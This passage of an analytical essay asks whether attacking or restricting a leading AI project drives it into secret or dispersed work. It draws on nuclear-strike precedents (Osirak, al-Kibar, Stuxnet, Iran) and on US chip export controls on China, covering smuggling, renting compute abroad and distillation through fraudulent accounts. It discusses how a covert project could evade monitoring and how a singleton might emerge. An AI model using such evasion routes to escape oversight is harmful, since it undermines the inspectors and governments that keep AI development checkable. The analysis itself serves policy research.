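His main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials and markets in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with less money and hardware than American companies used, while US export controls limited its access to chips. But DeepSeek had released a preview of the model the previous November, so the officials who were surprised had overlooked public information. R1 also caught up with the leading models of the time but did not overtake them. The example is good evidence that counting chips can mislead, but it provides little evidence about whether a project could hide a decisive lead.

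### Routes that are visible but hard to stop

A visible project can still survive an attack if it protects its data centres or divides its work among so many that losing one matters little. Dividing the work used to be impractical because the chips in a training run exchange huge amounts of data. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 398*, describes research at Google DeepMind that cut the communication needed for training across separate sites about a hundredfold. This further reduces the need for a single vast data centre.

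However, Baker and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that spreading the work across an extremely decentralised network would probably require many accomplices, any of whom might talk to an inspector. Dispersal therefore protects a project better from bombing than from informers. It suits a state that wants its programme to survive but doesn't mind if the world knows about it.

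Gradual economic dominance would not look like a bid for power. In one of Hoffman's scenarios, a company keeps its best AI for its own use, sells what the AI produces, and spends the profits on improving it. If investment in intelligence keeps earning more than any other investment, and the returns keep rising, the leader's advantage might eventually become insurmountable. Opponents could follow every stage in the company's accounts, but each stage would be legal, many customers would depend on the company by then, and no single site or training run would be an obvious target.

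This would take years, giving rivals time to respond. Hoffman himself gives reasons to expect them to catch up. The most profitable use of a leading AI may be to rent it out, which makes it available to anyone who can pay, including competitors. Other teams can also copy a proven method faster than the leader can discover the next one. Even a sudden economic takeover would need the cooperation of many people, and Hoffman thinks regulators might block it or delay it long enough for others to catch up. Competition law may work better than sabotage here, since regulators can act on a company's size without having to prove its intentions.

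### What secrecy costs a project

The best reply to the displacement argument is that a hidden project would be too slow. Training a model once is only a small part of the work, because researchers first have to test many ideas, and the tests also need compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. In this model, a hidden project with as many researchers as the leader but a hundredth of its research compute would advance at about an eighth of the leader's pace. If AI systems do most of the research, the amount of labour also depends on compute, and the hidden project's pace drops towards a hundredth of the leader's.

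A hidden project can avoid some of this by copying what others publish, but leading companies keep many of their methods secret, and some methods don't work well at small scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Davidson was asking whether such techniques make an intelligence explosion less likely, and concluded that the effect is probably small. But scale-dependent techniques are a handicap for a hidden project with little hardware, because the methods it copies were developed for much larger machines.

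More hardware would help a hidden project, but Hoffman noted that buying a large number of computers is likely to be noticed and that they take time to arrive. Renting would be quicker but, by his 2016 estimate, would cost about ten times as much. The supply of advanced chips is also unusually easy to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, a hidden project would have to rely on chips it had stockpiled before the controls began.

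A secret project also has trouble recruiting, partly because it has no public reputation. Hoffman adds that top researchers may be hard to persuade if the project serves a narrow interest. Anyone it hires could defect or blow the whistle, and Scher and Thiergart rate human sources among the most practical ways to detect secret AI work. The project must either do without customers or sell something that conceals how good its AI is. A government can fund such a project from its budget, so a state programme is more likely to take the hidden route than a company that depends on investors and sales.

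These disadvantages matter most to a project that has to keep up with open competitors, and less to one that can take its time while everyone else stands still. *AI 2040* takes that second possibility seriously. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, by one of its authors, lists covert projects among the major risks of an agreed slowdown, but rates a breakdown of the agreement itself as more likely.

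## What attacks on nuclear programmes did to those programmes

States have attacked one another's nuclear programmes since 1942. These attacks are the closest precedent on record for an attack on a leading AI project, and they can be used to test for displacement because there are two routes to a bomb. A reactor can produce plutonium, or an enrichment plant can concentrate the explosive isotope in natural uranium, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. A reactor is a large building that an enemy can find and bomb, whereas centrifuges can run in a tunnel. If attacks backfire in the way Hoffman suggested, bombing a country's reactor should push it towards secret enrichment. That happened in Iraq, though historians disagree about whether it brought Iraq any closer to a bomb.

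### Osirak

Iraq obtained its first reactor from the Soviet Union in 1968 and began to consider nuclear weapons about three years later. It then asked France for a reactor that would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. France instead agreed in 1975 to supply Osirak, a research reactor of a type much worse at making plutonium. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had promised not to build nuclear weapons and had to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog.

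It is unclear how serious Iraq was about building a bomb at this stage. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, declared in 1975 that buying the reactor was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. In December 1979 he reportedly ordered his scientists to build one, but that story comes from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi physicist whom a colleague and two former weapons inspectors accuse of exaggerating his own role.

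In 1979 Israeli agents sabotaged the core of Iraq's reactor while it was still in France. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the unfinished reactor near Baghdad in less than two minutes. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fields in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*.

Reiter collects several estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made. A very sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg and a cruder one more, so the last column gives the shortest plausible time to a first weapon.

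| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Years to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 0.6 |
| France | 4 kg | 1.3 |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 |

The research service of the US Congress was more sceptical still, estimating that a single warhead would probably take 10 to 30 years. Iraq would also have had to hide the work from French technicians, who were on site every day, and IAEA inspectors, who visited every few weeks. Making enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times. It would also have taken far more fuel than normal research, and France could have stopped the supply. Reiter concludes that Iraq could probably not have built a bomb this way.

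After the raid, Saddam released his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter puts the programme at 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack and 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. The attack may not explain all of that growth, because Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980.

The programme also became much harder to detect. Iraq stayed in the treaty on Jafar's advice, so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was gone while his team worked elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis to disperse their plants and hide the heat they gave off. Some of the secret research took place at Tuwaitha, the same centre where Osirak had stood. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) explain in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that the coalition's bombers had limited success against Iraq's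 nuclear plants in the 1991 Gulf War, partly because the coalition did not know which plants existed or where they were. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, the size of the enrichment programme was the biggest shock for the inspectors who searched Iraq after the war.

The fullest reassessment is *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists. It found that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed. The earlier effort had been "both directionless and disorganized", a phrase Fields quotes from the article. The paper also found that the attack forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make nuclear weapons ten years later.

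Defenders of the raid say it delayed an Iraqi bomb. In 2002 the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak put the delay at up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argued that the delay was just long enough, because Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended its chances of building one. Jeremy Tamsett makes the most careful version of this case, arguing that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which its engineers could not master in time. The CIA took a middle position in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), calling the strike a significant setback but judging that it had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions.

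Reiter answers that Iraq would have had no bomb by 1991 in any case, because its scientists had not yet solved several design problems common to plutonium and uranium weapons. He also thinks Iraq was making real progress with enrichment. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000. Jafar expected Iraq to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994, and the former inspector David Albright estimated that it would have enough for two by 1995.

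The two sides disagree mainly about Osirak. If the Israeli estimate was right and Iraq could have deceived the inspectors, the raid closed a route that might have produced a bomb's worth of plutonium within a year of the reactor starting. If the congressional estimate was right, enrichment was probably the faster route, and the raid pushed Iraq towards it. Reiter's evidence about fuel and inspections makes the second reading more likely. On either reading, the secret programme ended only because Saddam invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. Fields thinks that without the invasion Iraq could well have had a nuclear weapons capability by the mid-to-late 1990s.

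### Syria

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. American intelligence officials later identified it as a reactor that Syria had built with North Korean help. Syria denied this, cleared away the rubble and put up another building on the site. IAEA inspectors who visited in 2008 found traces of uranium.

Syria had never declared the reactor, so Israel was attacking a project that was already secret. Nobody has since found evidence of a larger programme or of a switch to enrichment. Fuhrmann and Kreps argue that the strikes on Iraq and Syria did as much damage as they did because both countries had concentrated their facilities in one place and relied on foreign suppliers. Such suppliers can become reluctant to help once an attack has stigmatised a programme. France, for example, refused to keep helping Iraq after 1981.

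Syria's restraint is harder to explain, since Iraq had also lost its main supplier but continued its programme. Iraq had oil revenue, several hundred nuclear scientists and a ruler who took a personal interest in the programme. Syria had much less to rebuild with, and civil war broke out in 2011. The strike on Syria is the best example of suppression that worked, but there is little evidence about what Syria's leaders would have done without the war.

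### Stuxnet

Sabotage can also be secret. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. It was part of a longer campaign in which attackers set off small explosions at nuclear sites and killed several scientists, as MP-IDSA's *The Israel–Iran War and the Nuclear Factor* recounts.

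Published estimates of Stuxnet's effect vary widely. Outside analysts based theirs on the number of centrifuges Iran removed at Natanz around the start of 2010, about 1,000 of roughly 9,000. American officials told reporters that the sabotage had delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years. Sceptics pointed out that Iran's output of enriched uranium recovered quickly and went on rising.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Fewer than half of the machines at Natanz were enriching uranium at the time, so if all the losses were among those, Iran lost about a quarter of its working capacity. If replacing them took six months, Iran lost only about six weeks' worth of output. An estimate of 18 months must therefore also include centrifuges that Iran would have installed if its engineers had not been looking for the fault. Outsiders can only guess how many that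 would have been, though they can count the machines that broke.

Iran kept expanding its programme afterwards. It cut its centrifuges sharply only under the 2015 nuclear agreement, when it took about two-thirds of them out of service. According to Fields, the IAEA was still certifying that Iran complied when the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. By June 2025 Iran had about 22,000 centrifuges at its three main sites.

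### Iran since June 2025

Iran's nuclear programme was far more advanced than Iraq's or Syria's had been. By 13 June 2025, Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to The Media Line's *UN Report Says Iran Expanded Nuclear Stockpile Before Israeli Strikes*. About 42 kg of this is enough for one bomb if enriched further to 90%. But the Arms Control Association's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* notes that US intelligence agencies consistently judged that Iran was not building a weapon.

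Iran had also learned from the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. In 2005 Reiter listed Iran and North Korea among the states that had dispersed and concealed their facilities because of that attack. An attack on one project can therefore make other projects harder to attack.

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left those plants with "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025). Early intelligence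 estimates of the setback ranged from several months to a few years (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability*, 2025).

Outsiders also lost sight of much of the programme. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The two sides agreed on new procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that by late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility except an unfinished power plant, but none of the damaged ones. Iran told the agency that continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that it would cooperate further if the threats ended. A government that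 expects more bombing has reason to hide what survived, though Iran may be using the threats as an excuse.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear facilities (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). After three months of war, the IAEA's overall assessment of the programme had hardly changed, according to Shafaq News. In June the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, and the head of the IAEA said inspections would go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). But by 19 November inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites. Murphy reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, and that Iran had not said what had happened to its highly enriched uranium.

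One Iranian enrichment plant has never been inspected. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying in November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, which the strikes hit. A tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain is another possible site for rebuilding, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*.

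Iran has less industrial capacity than before the strikes, and there is no public evidence that it has built a bomb or started a larger programme. But the missing uranium is already enriched to 60%, and most of the work of enrichment goes into reaching that level, so a hidden plant much smaller than Natanz could enrich it to weapons grade. Iran's intentions are just as uncertain. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, whose analysis Iran International summarises, thinks the strikes could strengthen those who want a bomb, but could also make it more attractive to keep the option open without building one, since Iran now knows how exposed it is to sabotage and air strikes.

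### Comparing the attacks

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began a systematic comparison in 2007, after the strike on Syria. They listed every strike on a nuclear facility since 1941 and every known case in which a state seriously considered one but held back. They then examined separately what leads states to attack and whether attacks delay the target's progress towards a bomb.

One study examined 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007. Only the Israeli strikes on Iraq and Syria took place in peacetime, and they caused fairly modest delays. The wartime attacks were less effective because bombers missed their targets or did not know where the important ones were. The most effective strikes came well before the country was close to a bomb, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

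In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps used these findings to argue that attacking Iran would probably not work, because its facilities were spread out, it might have secret ones, and it had the skilled people to rebuild without much foreign help. The 2025 strikes did more damage to known plants than readers of that argument might have expected. However, the whereabouts of the uranium and of the new plant at Isfahan are the kind of unknown that Fuhrmann and Kreps warned about.

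Braut-Hegghammer reached a similar view of timing in the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. She suggests that a state at an early stage of research may find rebuilding too costly and give up. One close to mastering the technology might give up or rebuild. One that has already mastered it can rebuild sooner, and its officials and scientists have a stake in doing so, so an attack may speed up its pursuit of a bomb. She calls this a plausible hypothesis, and three peacetime targets are too few to test it. Syria fits the hypothesis, but Iraq expanded its programme after being attacked even though it was less advanced than Iran, and Iran's response is still unknown.

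### The programmes nobody attacked

Comparing attacked programmes with unattacked ones is misleading because governments do not choose their targets at random. Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* found that states are more likely to strike when they believe the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The governments they target may also be the most determined to get a bomb. Suppose attacks have no effect, but 60% of determined governments expand their programmes over ten years and only 20% of less determined ones do. If states bomb only the determined governments, bombing will appear to triple the rate of expansion.

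Attackers also prefer targets they expect to hit, which can make attacks look more effective than they would be against the average programme. Israel, for example, could destroy a single reactor above ground. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme during the Cold War but did not, so nobody knows how China would have responded. Fear of the consequences may matter less than one would expect, however, because Fuhrmann and Kreps found little evidence that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers.

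Nobody can observe what Iraq would have done without the raid. Strict inspections might eventually have driven Saddam to start a secret programme anyway. Reiter accepts this possibility but thinks it would probably have happened later. The war with Iran might also have led Saddam to spend more.

Historians know so much about Iraq's nuclear programme because Iraq lost a war, after which inspectors searched the country and its scientists began to talk. If another government responded to an attack with a secret programme that nobody found, the attack would look successful. But a government that quietly gave up its programme for fear of an attack might leave no record either, and historians would not know that the threat had worked.

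### How an AI project differs

The countries attacked in these cases were far behind the world leaders in nuclear technology. Israel and the United States already had nuclear weapons when they attacked, so even a short delay helped them and did not put a third country in the lead. Delaying the leading AI project, by contrast, might let the next one overtake it. The closest nuclear parallel is the sabotage of the Vemork plant in occupied Norway in 1942 and 1943. The plant was Germany's only source of heavy water for its reactor research, and the Allies feared that Germany might get the bomb first, although it was in fact well behind.

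Software is also easier to preserve than a nuclear plant. When bombs destroy centrifuges, a government has to build new ones and enrich more uranium. An AI company can keep copies of its code and model weights in several places, so it may lose only hardware if one data centre is hit. It would still need other chips to continue training, and an attack could cause a long delay as long as chips are scarce. A trained model is more like Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium, which took years of industrial work to produce but is small enough to move and hide. A model is even easier to hide, and a thief can copy it without depriving the owner of it.

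IAEA inspectors visited Osirak regularly, and after the raid Iraq moved its weapons work out of their sight. AI companies have no equivalent of the IAEA, though they voluntarily admit a few outside evaluators. An attack on an AI project might therefore end less outside oversight than the raid on Osirak did, but it would be harder to tell afterwards what the project was doing.

Finally, a bomb programme poses little danger to the outside world until it produces a weapon, apart from the risk of a radiation accident. Historians can therefore judge an attack mainly by whether and when the target got a bomb. An AI system could cause a catastrophe while its developers are still training or testing it, so the finishing date is not enough to judge an attack on an AI project. A two-year delay might prevent an accident at a careless laboratory. But if the project restarts in secret with fewer people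 checking its work, it may be more dangerous than before the attack. The nuclear cases offer little guidance on this, because the threat from Iraq's programme did not depend on how carefully Jafar's engineers worked.

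## What chip export controls have done to Chinese AI development

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train advanced AI. These controls hold back a follower. When the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes them, revised its policy in January 2026, it cited the need to maintain America's "technological superiority". The controls can show whether suppression delays projects or pushes them onto other routes, but not what happens when the leader is suppressed, because a setback in China leaves American companies further ahead. They also provide little evidence about attacks on a single company, because they affect all of a country's developers at once.

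### What the United States blocked

The 2022 rules covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In October 2023 the US government added more types of equipment and extended the equipment licence requirement to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The most important machines are those that print circuits on silicon. Epoch AI expects that, without the advanced versions, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, will reach only about half the transistor density available to Nvidia until at least 2030. Since December 2024 the controls have also covered high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor.

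US controls on finished chips have tightened and then loosened. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules, and China bought almost $18 billion worth. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for the H20. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. In January 2026 the United States replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for stronger chips such as Nvidia's H200, under conditions that Baker McKenzie describes as strict.

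Until late 2026 a Chinese company could generally rent restricted chips in another country. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 limits much of this. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 counts for about 16,000 units, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s, far below the 10,000 that could train a model like most of Anthropic's from 2026. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

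The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts American companies that file monthly reports, as well as the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. BIS (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop the use of remote computing to circumvent the older restrictions. The government was responding to displacement that its own controls had encouraged.

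### Other ways to get computing power

Among China's substitutes for legally imported chips, smuggling has the best estimates. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, providing about a third of the country's computing power. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000. In the largest, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent many of them on to China.

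Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

The ban on the H20 shows how quickly smugglers can replace a legal supply. Imports of the chip had added about 220,000 H100-equivalents in roughly a year, or perhaps 50,000 a quarter. During the roughly three-month ban, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips, according to the Financial Times. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. The smuggled chips would have replaced most of the lost processing power, although some of them would have arrived even without the ban.

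*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) concludes that smuggling probably "significantly undermines" the controls. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips added about 50% to the computing power China had from legal imports and domestic production, but they made up only about 3% of the world's AI computing power.

Renting chips abroad is harder to measure. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, and that training abroad had increased steadily after the H20 restrictions. Reuters' *China’s tech giants move AI model training overseas to access Nvidia chips* (2025) repeated the report but could not immediately verify it. A May 2026 analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated that Chinese companies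 could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is several times all the AI computing power inside China. Cloud companies don't publish the number, and apparently don't give it to the US government either. Officials can count the chips that Nvidia sells to China more easily than those that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, so the controls have made Chinese AI development harder to monitor.

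China also makes its own chips. The main supplier is Huawei, a telecoms and electronics company whose AI chips are called Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. By number of chips, the 2026 figure is close to a quarter of Nvidia's output, but even the most powerful Ascend has only about half the processing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In total processing power, Huawei's 2026 output amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia.

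Much of the growth in Huawei's output came from foreign parts. The leading Ascend chip of 2025 contained processors made in Taiwan and memory made in South Korea. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's Ascend chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and another 750,000 use slower memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The stockpile thus delayed much of the memory controls' effect by about two years, and Huawei's growth so far is a poor guide to what it can produce without imports.

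Training on Huawei's Ascend chips has been difficult. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them with help from Huawei engineers, but never completed a training run and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, also reports that using Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model. There have since been signs of progress. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as already running popular models and beginning to train new ones. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

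Data centre size alone may no longer be the obstacle. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. This is only 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, but about eight times the 10,000 H100s mentioned above. How much of that capacity Chinese developers could put to use depends on Huawei's software, which is much less mature than Nvidia's.

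### Efficient methods and American models

Chinese developers have also tried to do more with each chip. SemiAnalysis gives the examples of processing many users' requests together and running the separate stages of a reply on different machines. Smaller models also save computing power. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3, which has about 750 billion parameters, roughly a quarter as many as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that the model beat Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some benchmarks.

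Prices are a less reliable sign of efficiency. In July 2026, a million tokens of output (about 750,000 words) cost $50 from Fable and $0.87 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to Fortune (2026). Part of that difference may come from profit margins and cheaper electricity. Developers everywhere are also finding ways to use less computing power, so only savings beyond that trend could count as a response to the controls.

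Another shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on answers from a more capable one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the Chinese models improved.

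Interconnects argues that distillation isn't the main reason Chinese laboratories keep up. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that Kimi K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance only by copying. But one person familiar with Z.ai told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay the company's next flagship model, GLM-5.5 (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Both views may be right, since distillation could save a developer months of work without supplying everything that makes its model good.

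### How far behind Chinese developers are

China has much less AI computing power than the United States. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made, according to Epoch AI's customs data. At the end of 2025, all the chips inside China, including smuggled ones, had the computing power of roughly 1.9 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of 1.7 million at the time.

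The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the American total grows at that rate, a country with a seventh as much computing power is roughly two years behind.

The gap in test scores between the best American and Chinese models shrank while the export controls were in force. Stanford's AI Index 2026, as quoted on the dashboard *US vs China*, puts it at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5. According to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*, Moonshot described K3's performance as approaching Fable's, and K3 ranked above Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on an Arena coding leaderboard.

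Release dates understate the American lead, though, because Anthropic had reportedly finished training the original Mythos five months before K3 appeared. Leaderboards also test only some abilities. Even so, a lag of several months is much shorter than the two years one would expect from the computing gap.

One reason may be that a developer needs only enough chips to train its own model, whereas much of a country's computing power goes to serving customers. China's chip shortage has been most visible in serving customers. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Z.ai restricted sign-ups for an earlier model for the same reason and, in February 2026, publicly asked chip suppliers for help. Turning customers away also leaves a developer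 with less money for its next model, so the shortage can slow research later.

The remote-access rule may have a more direct effect on training. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company usually leaves six months between major releases but expects that to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each release were still as big an improvement as before, a one-year interval would halve Moonshot's annual progress, and the company would fall another six months behind each year. But a longer interval might also allow a bigger improvement. The estimate comes from anonymous sources and assumes a complete loss of access, which hasn't happened.

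The rule's effect on Z.ai is less clear. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but had not done so a week after the rule took effect. The rule is too recent to explain much of that delay, though one source thought the rule could push the launch into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a new version of its 750-billion-parameter model, and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times as large.

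### What China would have done anyway

The controls clearly caused the chip smuggling, since nobody would smuggle chips they could buy freely. They probably also caused much of the move to foreign data centres. They are less clearly the cause of China's effort to make its own chips, which Hugging Face notes began years before the AI boom. SemiAnalysis compares that effort to China's exclusion of Google in the 2010s, which helped domestic internet companies grow. China also restricted the H20 just after Washington had allowed it again, which suggests that Beijing wanted domestic chips regardless of the controls.

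Past controls may have strengthened China's wish for its own chips by showing how easily Washington could cut off the supply. Geopolitechs argued in December 2025 that once Chinese customers and programmers settled on local systems, Nvidia might find the market closed even if the United States relaxed its rules. If so, even temporary controls would leave Washington with less power to restrain Chinese projects later. But that loss is still small. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

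The computing gap has other causes too. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even without export controls, they could not have bought as many chips. In eWeek's *China's 'AI Tigers' Pounce*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that access to capital allowed Chinese start-ups to keep pace.

The price of smuggled chips suggests that lack of money isn't the only obstacle for Chinese buyers. Epoch AI reports that these chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so at least some buyers wanted more than they could get legally. The controls may be keeping out a large amount of computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if the United States exported three million H200s in 2026, they would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.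 However, Chinese companies might not have the money, or Beijing's permission, to buy that many.

It would also help to compare Chinese developers with companies elsewhere that have similar funding and unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. If those companies also trail the American leaders by several months or more, the controls probably explain little of the Chinese lag. To see how the controls have affected domestic chipmaking, researchers could compare the growth in Huawei's chip output since 2022 with its earlier output and plans. That comparison should leave out chips that depend on foreign stockpiles.

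The new rule makes the effect of restricting chips easier to isolate because it exempts recommendation systems. A Chinese company that develops both recommendation systems and language models can keep renting foreign chips for its recommendation systems but may lose them for its language models. If progress on its language models slows while its recommendation systems keep improving, lack of money is an unlikely explanation. Stronger safeguards against distillation could still be responsible, since they arrived at about the same time and affect only the language models. Developers that rent many chips abroad but make little use of American models' answers would therefore provide better evidence of the rule's effect.

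Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K4, may give an early indication of the rule's effect. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company planned to make K4 significantly larger than K3 and was looking for more of Nvidia's advanced chips. On Moonshot's usual schedule, K4 would come out around January 2027, before the deadline for existing data centres to get a licence, so the model after it will be a better test of the rule.

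## Delay that does not prevent a singleton

US export controls can succeed by slowing Chinese AI development without stopping it, because the United States is ahead and benefits if China falls further behind. But delay is not enough for someone who attacks the leading project to prevent a singleton, because the same process can still produce one more slowly. Hoffman lists this as the second effect in *Paths to singleton*.

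A delay that only postpones a singleton is a failure for anyone who wanted no singleton at all. But many people who want to slow AI don't expect to prevent superintelligence. The agreement in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* only delays its arrival from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's researchers think people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down so that the world is ready. For people with this view, a delay succeeds if it makes superintelligence safer when it comes. That depends on which projects the delay affects, when it happens and how people use the time.

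### Delaying one project or all of them

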